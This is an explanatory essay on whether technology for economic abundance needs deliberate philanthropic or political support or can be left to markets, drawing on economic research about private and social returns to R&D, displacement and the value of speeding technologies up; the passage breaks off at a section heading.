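# Does technology for economic abundance need deliberate support, or do markets supply it well enough?

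## The question and the argument, premise by premise

Abundance technology is technology that mainly makes ordinary goods and services cheaper and more plentiful, in fields such as energy, robotics, food, housing and medicine. People who plan for the arrival of advanced AI disagree about whether this technology needs their help. Some think companies already have ample reason to build it, so the little money, talent and political effort not driven by profit should go to problems no company will solve. Others think that how well a society copes with mass job loss, great-power rivalry and catastrophic risk may depend on how soon abundance arrives, in what form and for whom.

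Suppose a foundation with $20 million is considering two proposals. One would bring cheap household robots to market sooner, and the other would pay for early detection of new pathogens.

The detection proposal resembles a real one. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reports in *Building a three-day early warning* that the OpenAI Foundation gave it $17.2 million, largely to cut its detection system's end-to-end time from fourteen days to three. Existing methods look for known pathogens, so they can miss new or engineered ones. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, proposes sequencing the genetic material in a sample without deciding beforehand what to look for, then using AI models to analyse billions of the resulting sequences a day.

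When a household buys a robot to do housework, the household saves time and the manufacturer gets paid. Nobody can sell a pandemic warning that way, because it also protects people who did not pay for it. In the United States, much of the money for pandemic monitoring comes from public budgets. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the national wastewater monitoring system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. The article also reports a White House request for a 12.5 per cent cut in the health department's discretionary budget, though monitoring itself has support in both parties. RAND's figure assumes that the pandemic happens, so the expected benefit in any given year is much smaller. Even so, funding the warning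 seems an easy decision for the foundation, because companies will build the robots without its help and perhaps nobody else will pay for the warning.

### Terms, and three questions that often run together

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist who writes the blog Continuations, distinguishes sufficiency, which means enough to satisfy human needs, from abundance, which would also satisfy human wants and may therefore have no upper limit. Abundance technology is anything that brings ordinary goods closer to either state, even if it achieves neither, such as a cheaper solar panel, a factory-built house or a robot that does the laundry. A pathogen sensor doesn't count, since its main effect is to reduce a danger. Some cases are borderline, such as higher-yielding crops, which feed people and may also prevent wars over food.

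Strategic attention means money, talent or political effort that people direct at a technology for its wider effects rather than for profit. A senator who spends a year rewriting the permit rules for power lines is giving strategic attention, but a venture fund that backs a robot maker for profit is not, however much good the robots do. A large example is the fund described in Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). The philanthropic funder, then called Open Philanthropy, committed at least $120 million over three years to faster growth, scientific progress and a lower cost of living.

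Transition risks are dangers that arise while a society adapts to advanced AI: mass job loss, conflict, concentrated power, misuse and loss of control over AI systems. Job loss already has small precedents. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) describes a study of more than three million postings on a freelancing platform. Within months of ChatGPT's arrival, demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30 per cent, and demand for the most routine writing, such as "About Us" pages, fell by half. Only the buyers of translation, not the translators, had reason to call this abundance. Other transition risks have no precedent yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how countries that skimp on safety could pull ahead of more careful ones, and how reckless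 groups could use engineered bioweapons for blackmail.

The argument raises three separate questions: whether abundance is good, whether it will come anyway, and whether extra effort now changes anything important. Coefficient Giving defends its fund by pointing out that growth has raised living standards and arguing that regulations keep goods artificially scarce. A reader can accept both points, agree that abundance is good and won't come without help, and still doubt that the fund's money reduces any transition risk.

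Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, took the opposite position in a post titled "The future of AI is already written". Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Even if Mechanize is right that full automation will come whatever anyone does, its date and the order in which machines take over different kinds of work would still be open. Wenger, on Continuations, raises the separate issue of ownership. He expects growth to increasingly benefit the owners of capital, and he thinks enthusiasts for AI-made abundance overlook who will hold power. If he is right, abundance could be inevitable and still do little for most people.

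### The argument in four steps

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, gave the case for leaving abundance to the market in a few lines. He was explaining why he and Anthropic, the AI company he heads, talk so much more about risks than about benefits. Powerful market forces, he wrote, drive the development of AI and many of its benefits, which seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, whereas human action can greatly change the risks. He was choosing what to talk about, not advising a foundation. But the reasoning carries over to money and talent, and spelled out it has four steps:

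1. Abundance technology pays its makers well.
2. Where a technology pays well, investors and engineers move in soon, so extra effort adds little.
3. Strategic effort is scarce and has better uses.
4. Abundance technology therefore deserves little of it.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and each is weaker than it first looks. A technology can pay well but not enough, because a company decides by its private return (what it gains itself) rather than the social return (what everyone gains, including the company). In an invented example, a robot might earn its maker a billion dollars and still arrive years later than it should, if the public would gain a hundred billion from having it sooner.

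The premise about investors depends on the word "soon". Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts a version of it, with gaps, for valuable AI applications. Amodei gives a counterexample from biology in the same essay that makes the market argument. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR gene editing since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes at will. He adds that such discoveries are often delayed many years because the scientific community gives promising directions too little support. This delay came before there was a product to sell, so it is stronger evidence against relying on profit to fund early research than against relying on it to fund a household robot, which any investor can picture.

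The premise about better uses is a comparison. Testing it means naming the alternatives, such as the forecasting, negotiation and treaty-monitoring tools in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), and showing that an extra dollar or engineer does more there than in robotics. The conclusion is that technology for abundance deserves "little" strategic attention, which still allows for some, most naturally in the cases where the premises fail.

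### The reply

Critics of the argument make three claims, which different people hold in different combinations.

Companies may build the wrong kinds of plenty, or something may stop them from building the right ones. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points to goods that markets tend to undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and to research that is risky and expensive at the outset. Its examples include medical treatments that no one can patent and basic neuroscience with no immediate commercial use. The Niskanen Center's *Abundance of what?* lists three American cases of obstruction: zoning rules have made housing unaffordable in metropolitan areas across the country, permit requirements slow the building of clean energy, and weak public administration has pushed the cost of a mile of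 road or track to several times what other advanced countries pay. The distinction matters to a funder because a grant can provide the money that a drug without a patent lacks. A block of flats that zoning forbids already has willing investors, so more capital would not get it built, but political effort could help.

Another claim is that early plenty eases the transition by calming rivals, making societies more careful or cushioning people who lose their jobs. A Forethought paper gives reasons for the first two effects. If leaders understood how much everyone stood to gain from a well-managed transition, they might care less about getting a slightly bigger share. And people tend to spend more on safety as they get richer. The same paper grants that a few people could capture most of the wealth. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* considers what could happen if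 AI speeds up the economy well before anything like superintelligence appears. Society could become richer, learn to handle advanced technology and be willing to pay for safety, or small elites could rule a growing class of unemployed people and make decisions behind closed doors. The article lists advanced robotics in household services among the possible early changes, so the foundation's robots could be part of either outcome.

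The remaining claim is that small speed-ups can matter a great deal. When AI moves fast, systems a few months apart can differ widely in ability, and a modest speed-up can bring a protective capability into use before the danger it guards against. Forethought makes this point about tools that reduce risk directly. It allows that AI for growing crops might also help, if hunger makes war more likely and war makes worse catastrophes more likely, but ranks such indirect routes lower. The point applies to abundance technology only if that technology also protects against some harm. If cheap robots ease job loss, getting them a year before the layoffs could matter a great deal. Otherwise, a year's speed-up means an extra year of easier housework, which is worth having but doesn't justify diverting scarce strategic effort.

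A funder who wants to raise living standards therefore needs only the reply's claim about missing and obstructed goods. If the aim is to lower transition risks, the funder also has to show that abundance lowers them.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists often compare problems by three properties. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of it people could solve by putting in more effort. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives relative to its importance, and in the arithmetic it enters as the proportion by which an extra dollar enlarges the effort already under way:

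good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra dollar)

The units cancel, and the argument against supporting abundance depends mainly on the last factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies spend $10 billion a year on household robots and that all funders together spend $100 million a year on detecting new pathogens. The foundation's $20 million would increase spending on robots by 0.2 per cent and on detection by 20 per cent. Robots would have to be a hundred times better on importance and tractability combined to be an equally good use of the grant. Gaps this large between fields are plausible. Fist and colleagues put funding for technical research against AI misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) at roughly $100 million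 a year, which is small compared with what companies spend to build AI.

Neglectedness can mislead, though. A field may have few workers because the work is hopeless, and a crowded field may still contain neglected problems. The reply to the market argument uses all three properties: unpatentable drugs are neglected within a rich industry, abundance that eased tensions between rivals would be more important than its market price suggests, and a short speed-up at the right moment could achieve more than the same one in quiet times.

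### Choosing the order of technologies

Both sides rest on the idea that people can choose, within limits, which technologies come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, named this idea differential technological development in *Existential risks* (2002). His starting premise, that a technology with large commercial potential probably can't be prevented, is close to the market argument. But he thought people can influence how fast a technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, so his original list already included pathogen detection. He also described reducing existential risk as a neglected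 global public good, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly. Household robots fit his definition only loosely, because they are beneficial but don't protect anyone from other technologies, unless abundance itself turns out to be protective.

Bostrom restated the definition in 2019, giving more weight to existential risks. In 2023 the programmer Vitalik Buterin argued for a broad programme of defensive technology that would avoid centralised control. By then the idea had begun to guide funding, and Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, asked whether anyone could apply it reliably. A missile shield looks defensive, but its owner may be more tempted to strike first. Bostrom had listed superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early because it could help protect against nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many people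 would classify it that way now, and wonders how much such classifications depend on people's current worries.

He also disputes the premise about commercial potential. Opposition to nuclear power made some reactor designs so expensive to develop that nobody built them, which suggests to him that public sentiment can create or destroy a technology's commercial potential. If so, a technology's profitability depends on current rules and attitudes, and political effort can change both.

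Nielsen's main question is how a liberal society could bring its market into line with differential technological development. In some cases the market is already in line. The Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed in its first year. Rival manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft because passengers bore the risk and everyone could see it. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. It works badly when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, is spread thinly over many people or is hard to measure. A household robot that injured its owner would probably set off the loop at once, but an undetected pathogen would not, because no customer had paid for a warning. Nielsen's partial remedies include taxes on risk, a venture fund for protective technology, and contracts that help groups pay for shared goods. He admits that he has described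 the problem better than he has solved it.

The premises and the claims in the reply call for different kinds of evidence, which the later parts take in this order:

| Premise or claim | What would test it | Part |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance technology pays its makers well | The share of an innovation's value that its makers keep | How much of an innovation's value goes to those who pay for it |
| Investors and engineers move in soon; against this, small changes in timing matter | How much earlier a technology arrives because of added effort | What extra effort adds where companies already invest |
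| Companies build the wrong kinds of plenty, or meet obstacles | Cases of unprofitable goods, and of profitable goods that rules or shortages hold back | What profit leaves undone: neglected goods, and goods blocked by rules and bottlenecks |
| Early plenty eases rivalry | How rivals behave when they expect large shared gains | Whether expected plenty makes rivals readier to compromise |
| Early plenty lowers catastrophic risk | The effect of growth on danger and on spending for safety | Whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe |
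| Early plenty cushions job loss | What falling prices do for people without wages | Whether cheaper goods protect people who lose their work |
| Strategic effort has better uses | Results of comparable effort on other problems | What the same effort could achieve elsewhere |
| Abundance technology deserves little strategic attention | All of the above together | What the evidence supports |

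## How much of an innovation's value goes to those who pay for it

Companies usually profit from the research they carry out. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, reviewed the statistical literature on research and development (R&D) and concluded that companies earn somewhat more on it than on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. It is therefore plausible that abundance technology pays its makers well. But they also found that the return to society as a whole is higher still, although many studies measure it imprecisely. A company that budgets by its own return will therefore turn down some projects that would be worthwhile for society.

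### Why private and social returns differ

Economists usually trace the explanation to two papers. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), pointed out that basic research is often useful in industries far from the company that paid for it, so companies will spend less on it than society would want. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treated an invention as information, which is expensive to discover and cheap to copy. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge an idea without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay.

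Suppose a company spends $1 billion teaching a household robot to fold laundry. (The figures in this example and the next two are invented.) Rivals buy the robot, take it apart and copy its grip. A maker of hospital equipment uses the same grip in a machine that turns patients in bed. A family that would have paid $15,000 for the robot buys it for $10,000, so it keeps $5,000 of the value. The company that paid for the research receives none of these gains. A patent might stop the copying for some years, but it wouldn't change the family's gain and might not cover the hospital machine.

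*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) gives real examples of all three kinds of spillover. Competitors could learn from Henry Ford's assembly line, and hospitals everywhere could adopt the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The smartphone became a platform for millions of applications that its makers did not write. Einstein's general relativity turned out to be essential to satellite positioning, and so to ride-hailing companies founded almost a century later. Practically all the commercial value of basic research comes through later inventions.

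Other effects, mainly business stealing, push companies towards doing too much research. For example, an established company might supply a market that has settled at a million robots a year. Each robot costs $10,000 to build and sells for $12,000, so the company earns $2 billion a year. If a newcomer learns to build the same robot for $9,900, it can sell it for a few dollars under $12,000, take every customer and earn about $2.1 billion a year. Society gains only the $100 saved on each robot, or $100 million a year, because the other $2 billion has just moved from one company to another. The newcomer would therefore have been willing to spend far more on the research than the saving was worth.

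Patent races waste money in a different way, by duplicating research. If a patent on the grip is worth $1 billion, five companies with equal chances might each spend $150 million pursuing it, because a one-in-five chance of $1 billion is worth $200 million. Together they spend $750 million, and four of them may only have brought the grip forward by a few months. Research can also make later research more expensive if the easy discoveries are made first.

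In theory, therefore, companies could do too little research or too much, depending on how large the spillovers are compared with business stealing and duplication. Economists have tried to measure this balance in several ways.

### What innovators keep

The best-known estimate, from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), is that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. Nordhaus compared productivity with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of the value they created, their profits should have climbed as productivity rose, but most of the gain reached buyers as lower prices. He estimated that innovators captured around 7 per cent at first, and that competition then removed roughly a fifth of their extra profit each year.

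Innovation can be profitable even when companies keep only a small share of its value. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on investment and risk, so the 2.2 per cent is what companies earned after recovering their costs. A small share of a very large gain may also be enough to justify the research. A robot maker that would earn $1 billion from a $100 billion benefit will still go ahead if the research costs $300 million. The small share is a problem for projects where it doesn't cover the cost, and we can't tell from an average across the whole economy how many of those there are.

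*Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2026) summarises a more recent estimate by Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan, who studied US Department of Energy grants to small businesses. Some states topped up these grants under matching policies, so certain companies received extra money for reasons unrelated to how productive they were. This let the researchers separate the effect of the money from the quality of the firm. They also used language software to match the wording of grant announcements to patent categories, because citations alone would have missed about half the spillovers.

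For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced three more. Myers and Lanahan put the recipients' share of the technological value at 25 to 50 per cent, more than ten times Nordhaus's figure. The two estimates don't really conflict, because Myers and Lanahan counted patents, so their estimate excludes consumer benefits that Nordhaus's includes, such as lower electricity bills from a better battery.

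### Separating shared knowledge from lost customers

Neither estimate shows how much of a company's profit comes at its rivals' expense. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, found a way to separate this effect from technology spillovers. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the work with more companies and data up to 2015.

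The method is possible because companies with similar technology don't always have the same customers. A firm that makes robot arms for car factories and one that makes artificial hands might hold very similar patents but never compete for a sale. If the arm maker does more research, the hand maker should benefit from the knowledge. But when two firms sell the same product and build it differently, one firm's research mostly threatens the other's sales.

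The economists scored each pair of companies on how closely their patents overlapped across 426 technology classes and, separately, on how closely their sales overlapped across industries. For each company, they then added up all other companies' research, weighted first by the patent score and then by the sales score. The first total measured the useful knowledge around the company, and the second measured the research its competitors were doing. To check that research was causing the changes in performance and not the reverse, they used changes in state and federal tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some companies for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

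In the later study, which covers 1,985 American companies, a 1 per cent increase in the surrounding pool of related research went with a 0.231 per cent increase in a company's output. A 1 per cent increase in its own research stock raised its output by only 0.015 per cent. More research by competitors lowered its market value, by 0.086 per cent for each 1 per cent. The economists assumed that half of this loss was lost output and the rest lower prices. If competitors' research costs a company that much, its own research should take a similar amount from them, so half of 0.086 belongs in the private return. The median company in the sample had output worth 2.345 times its research stock, which turns the percentages into returns per dollar:

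social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6 per cent

Society's return is about four times the company's. The ratio was lower in the 2013 study of 705 companies, where society's return was 55.0 per cent and the companies' was 20.7 per cent.

About 10 of the 13.6 percentage points of private return come from business stealing, which means taking customers from rivals, and only 3.5 come from making the company itself more productive. On these numbers, sceptics are right that companies do research largely to compete for customers. But the knowledge that leaks to other firms adds about 54 points to the social return, so research meant to beat rivals also helps many others.

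The calculation treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected, and it covers only listed companies with patents. It also measures output by sales, so it still leaves out the benefit to the family that would have paid $15,000 for its robot. Earlier studies had disagreed widely, and Jones and Summers cite some that found little or no benefit from other firms' research. The factor of four could easily be two or six, but it would take a much larger error for the return to society to be lower than the return to the firm.

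### A calculation for the whole economy

Jones and Summers imagine a country that stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects, which lets them avoid tracing spillovers from firm to firm. The country saves a year of research spending, which in the United States has averaged about 2.7 per cent of national income, but every later improvement arrives a year late. Since income per person has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year, people are about 1.8 per cent poorer in every future year than they would have been.

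To compare a permanent loss with a one-off saving, economists use a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of waiting. At 5 per cent, losing 1.8 per cent of income for ever is as bad as losing 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 per cent, of one year's income now. The benefit of a dollar of research is then:

benefit per dollar = (growth rate / discount rate) / research share of income

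= (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

So a dollar of research returns about $13 of benefit in today's money. Business stealing cancels out because the calculation uses national income, where one firm's gain offsets another's loss. The 2.7 per cent already includes spending on failed projects and duplicated work.

The answer is sensitive to the discount rate. At 1 per cent the benefit is $66.70 per dollar, and at 10 per cent it is $6.70. It also depends on giving research the credit for all growth in income per person, immediately and with no other costs. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time:

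| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years, a middling estimate | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| A third of growth comes from added buildings and machines, not from research | $8.90 |
| New ideas need new equipment, so companies' net investment counts as a cost | $5.30 |
| All investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost | $4.00 |

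The equipment corrections matter most for abundance technology, because a design for a better solar cell produces no electricity until someone builds the factory and installs the panels. Research spending is 2.7 per cent of income, and the investment needed to raise capital per person is about another 6.3 per cent. The true cost of the same growth is therefore 9 per cent of income, and the benefit per dollar falls by 70 per cent. The gain to society is the same, but it comes from both the research and the capital investment.

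Workers also find improvements while doing their ordinary jobs. If half of all productivity growth came free this way, the lowest figure in the table would fall from $4 to $2. Other corrections raise the estimates. Official statistics tend to miss improvements in quality, so real growth is probably faster than measured, and an extra 1.1 percentage points a year would raise the original $13.30 to $21.50. National income also leaves out most of the value of living longer. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 per dollar as a conservative figure and regard $10 or even $20 as reasonable.

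These figures are all averages over past research, but a funder needs to know the return on the next dollar, which may go to a weaker idea or a less able team. Jones and Summers estimate this with growth models in which extra researchers get in each other's way to varying degrees. In the most pessimistic version they report, doubling the research effort produces only 17 per cent more new ideas, but an extra dollar still returns $3.70. Their other versions give between $6 and a little over $11.

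However, national income is a poor measure of danger. A technology that raised income while making a catastrophe more likely would count as pure gain until the catastrophe happened. The calculation is therefore strong evidence that research as a whole has benefited society, but much weaker evidence about any technology whose main side effects are risks.

### More research, but of which kind?

*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) concludes that the best amount of research spending is at least two to four times the actual amount. It links the company-level studies to a model of economic growth, in which society should keep adding research until the return on the last dollar falls to the return on other investments. It also concludes that the usual statistical estimates of the social return are a lower bound. For a country that spends 2.7 per cent of its income on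 research, two to four times as much would be about 5 to 11 per cent.

Public research also seems to have high returns. Innovation Growth Lab reports that Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent on American public research outside defence. That is far above the 57.7 per cent that Lucking and colleagues found for company research, though the methods differ too much for a close comparison.

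These results weaken the claim that markets supply enough innovation. They are less useful to a foundation deciding whether to spend $20 million on household robots or pathogen detection, because they apply to research in general. If society gains four dollars for every dollar a company earns in every field, governments have a good reason to offer tax credits for all research, but that is no reason to favor robots. Pathogen detection also has spillovers, which make up almost all of its benefit.

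To favour an abundance technology on these grounds, a funder would need evidence that the gap between its private and social return is wider than usual. Bloom and colleagues found that small companies' research brings a lower social return than large companies' research, because small companies tend to work in technical niches where few others can use what they learn. A grant to a robotics start-up might therefore benefit others less than the same research in a large company's laboratory. The gap is wider for basic research, which has such scattered uses that no company could charge for them all. For example, a new way for machines to sense touch could help surgeons, farmers and warehouse workers, but its discoverer would receive little of the money. A company that made its robot's motor slightly quieter, by contrast, would mostly take customers from other robot makers.

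A wide gap between private and social returns also doesn't show who benefits. Innovation Growth Lab notes that companies often share the profits from patents unevenly with their workers. It adds that most studies of research still measure wages, patents and company growth, and that there is no agreed way to measure inclusion or social mobility. An innovation can have a high social return and still cause large losses for particular people, such as the translators whose work disappeared after ChatGPT was released.

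### Whether AI companies spend too little or too much

There may be underinvestment in AI even though the sums going into it are very large. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan well over $600 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips that fill them. Most of this money is for building rather than research, so the estimates for R&D don't apply directly. The closest comparison is the versions of the Jones and Summers calculation that count equipment as a cost, in which society still gets back four or five dollars for each dollar spent.

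The amount companies spend reflects what they expect to earn, but it doesn't show whether they have stopped too soon. Suppose a company requires a 10 per cent return and builds data centres until the next one would earn only 9 per cent. If that data centre would also have brought people outside the company a return of 20 per cent a year, society loses when the company stops, whether it has already spent $6 million or $600 billion. People who argue for leaving abundance to the market tend to overlook this. Heavy spending is good evidence that a field is crowded, which matters a great deal to a funder comparing causes, but it does little to show that spending has reached the level that would be best for everyone.

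Consumers seem to have kept most of the value of AI so far. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They asked Americans to choose between keeping access to the tools for a month and giving them up for money. The average user wanted $98 to give them up. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, while AI companies took in about $7 billion from American sales. On those figures, the companies received around 7 per cent of the value to users.

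The comparison is rough. Revenue isn't profit, and the companies were spending far more than they earned. Many people were using free versions, so the companies' share could rise if they start charging for these or add advertising. The estimate also leaves out people who gain or lose from the tools without using them, such as patients whose doctors work faster and writers who get fewer commissions. Still, it fits Nordhaus's finding that buyers got most of the benefit in older industries.

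Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built the GATE model (2025) to estimate how much a society should invest if AI could eventually do all human work. In the model, spending on chips and better algorithms lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. A planner chooses how much to consume and how much to invest in AI each year. With the model's standard settings, the best level of investment is many times what companies spend now, because full automation would make everyone so much richer that reaching it sooner is worth large sacrifices.

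This result follows fairly directly from the assumptions. The planner knows that enough computing power will automate the economy and roughly how much is enough, whereas real investors could spend the money and find that the technology had stalled. The model also leaves out wars, accidents and misuse, so earlier automation is almost always better in it. People who worry about transition risks will object most to that omission. The model is useful mainly for showing that present spending would be far too low if its premises were true, but it can't show that they are.

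The opposing argument is that AI companies are racing each other and spend too much. Several companies spend enormous sums to train very similar systems, much like the five robot makers competing for their patent. Customers can switch assistants in minutes, so a slightly better model may earn its owner a lot of money, mostly by taking business from the others. Each company may also believe that whoever first builds a much more capable system will keep the lead. If so, it will pay for a chance to win even when society gains little from having one winner rather than another. Lucking and colleagues call this an "arms race". They found that spillovers outweighed it on average, but also that rivals' research budgets had become more closely linked, with companies tending since the mid-1990s to do more research when their competitors do. That could be a healthy response to new opportunities, or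 companies could be spending more just to keep up with each other.

Competition among AI companies has benefits that a count of duplicated training runs would miss. It lowers prices, which is one reason users keep so much of the value, and rivals learn from each other's methods. But the data end in 2015, and an average over thirty years of ordinary products may be a poor guide to an industry whose leaders think they are competing for a decisive advantage. A harder problem is that if racing leads companies to skimp on safety, some of the harm will fall on people who neither invest in AI nor use it. AI companies probably ignore both the benefits they create for others, which leads them to invest too little, and the risks, which leads them to invest too much. Estimates of consumer surplus can't show which effect is larger.

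Investors can lose heavily on spending that still benefits society. Many of those who paid for fibre-optic cable in the 1990s lost their money, but internet companies later used the cable cheaply. Conversely, a company can make a great deal of money from a product that mostly displaces its rivals' products and may add little value for society.

The usual argument that markets underinvest in research applies better to household robots than to the most advanced AI systems. A robot that cleans slightly better is unlikely to give its maker a permanent advantage over everyone else, and the safety loop that Nielsen describes should limit the harm it does. Society would therefore probably gain from more robot research than companies will pay for. A foundation could fund some of the extra research, provided that companies didn't respond by cutting their own budgets.

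## What extra effort adds where companies already invest

If companies responded to a robotics grant by cutting their own research, the grant would mostly save them money. Displacement is the share of an added effort that others cancel out by doing less. Suppose the foundation spends its $20 million on better robot hands, and manufacturers then drop $12 million of similar work. Displacement is 60 per cent, and the field gains only $8 million of research.

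A grant that displaces nothing may still achieve little if someone else would soon have done the same work. The counterfactual speed-up is how much earlier a technology arrives because of an effort. If the foundation's laboratory invents a better hand in 2028, and a company would otherwise have invented it in 2029, the speed-up is one year, however long people use it. People who say that investors and engineers soon move into any profitable field are claiming that displacement there is high, or that speed-ups are short.

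### Why added effort might make little difference

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives three reasons why extra effort may do little to speed up a use of AI that companies already invest in. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. They may also do less when someone else does the work, so progress returns to its old path unless the extra effort continues. And automation may make today's work very easy to repeat. For example, a team might spend two years writing software to control a robot arm, then lose its lead when an AI system can write the same software in a day. Work can also become irrelevant, as earlier translation software did when deep learning overtook it.

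Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, but argues that "the market has gaps, and needs time to work". Money and talent are still flowing into AI, which suggests that good opportunities remain. A funder might bring the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications forward by a few weeks or months. The gain might be many months or even years for applications that are hard to envision, poorly rewarded or held up by other constraints. Forethought offers no measurements to support these judgements.

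Even where companies compensate for outside effort, they might take a year or two to adjust. Forethought also suggests looking for work that AI will be slow to take over, such as experiments that depend on human participants or on the pace of biology. General datasets are a safer investment than software for one AI model because they are more likely to remain useful when the next model appears. A funder can also try to encourage companies to invest more, perhaps through a successful demonstration. Household robots are hard to place on this scale. Their obvious commercial value suggests that outside effort would speed them up by weeks, but people have to test them in real kitchens, which slows everyone down.

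Even a short gain can matter a lot when a defence has to be ready before a danger appears. Suppose that a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear on any day in the next two years, and that the defence against it will be ready in one year. There is a 50 per cent chance that the danger comes first. Finishing the defence three months sooner cuts that chance to 37.5 per cent, and finishing it a week sooner cuts it by about one percentage point. The three-month gain would be very valuable even if a company would otherwise have built the same defence three months later.

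For an ordinary product, the value of a speed-up is roughly what the product is worth per year multiplied by the number of years gained.

### A worked example

Suppose two technologies are both five years away at present rates of spending. (The figures here are illustrative, not forecasts.) Companies spend $725 billion a year on the first, on the scale of the AI investment plans described earlier, and $200 million a year on the second. A funder can add $100 million a year to either technology until it arrives.

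Assume that the speed of progress varies with the square root of yearly spending, so a field has to quadruple its budget to go twice as fast. This is a simple way to allow for duplicated work and for the fact that the best people and ideas usually get money first. The time to arrival, in years, is then:

time to arrival = 5 × √(old spending / new spending)

In the crowded field the added money hardly changes the ratio, and the technology arrives about 3 hours early. In the small field spending rises by half, so the technology arrives in 4.08 years, about 11 months early. But the first technology might be far more valuable:

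| | Crowded field | Small field |
|---|---|---|
| Spending before the addition | $725 billion a year | $200 million a year |
| Time gained | about 3 hours | about 11 months |
| Value of the technology | $10 trillion a year | $1 billion a year |
| Value of the time gained | about $3.4 billion | about $0.9 billion |
| Cost to the funder | $500 million | about $410 million |
| Value per dollar | about $6.90 | about $2.25 |

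The funder budgets $500 million over five years in both cases, but spends less in the small field because the work finishes sooner. The crowded field still gives three times as much per dollar, although the time gained is more than 2,500 times shorter. For an addition that is small compared with the field, the arithmetic reduces to:

value per dollar = value of the technology per year / (2 × spending per year)

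The five years cancel out of the calculation, so the result depends on how valuable the technology is relative to what people already spend on it. Heavy existing investment is therefore not by itself a reason to stay out of a field. If the first technology were worth $1 trillion a year instead of $10 trillion, though, each dollar would bring only 69 cents of benefit.

Companies don't spend the extra dollar that would return $6.90 because most of that return would go to other people. If they expected to keep 14.5 per cent of the technology's value, they would stop spending when the last dollar earned them exactly one dollar, though the chance to take sales from rivals can lead them to spend more. Crowded fields are therefore most promising for a funder where companies keep a small share of the value they create.

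The calculation so far assumes that nobody reacts to the added money. Suppose instead that companies in the crowded field cut their own spending by $85 million for every $100 million the funder adds. The technology would then arrive only about 27 minutes early, a gain worth roughly $520 million, barely more than the cost. If this displacement exceeded 85.5 per cent, the funder would pay more than the speed-up is worth, though society's loss could be smaller because companies would use the money they saved for something else. If nobody cut back in the small field, that field would become the better choice once displacement in the crowded field passed about 67 per cent.

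The square root is a guess. It implies that doubling research brings 41 per cent more progress, but in the most pessimistic model that Jones and Summers report, doubling brings only 17 per cent more new ideas. On that assumption the crowded field returns about $3.10 per dollar and breaks even at 68 per cent displacement. The formula also works only if money can speed up whatever is holding the technology back. If everyone is waiting for the results of a two-year trial, hiring more engineers won't produce them sooner. And three hours is an average, since most grants to such a large field would change nothing and an occasional one might save weeks.

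The same method gives the foundation a rough comparison. With the invented budgets used earlier, $10 billion a year for household robots and $100 million for pathogen detection, a $20 million grant spent in one year would bring either the robots forward by about nine hours or better detection forward by about five weeks. The two grants would be equally good only if a year of household robots were worth about 95 times as much as a year of better detection. That is possible if no serious pathogen appears for decades, but very unlikely if one appears next spring.

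### Evidence from grants to small companies

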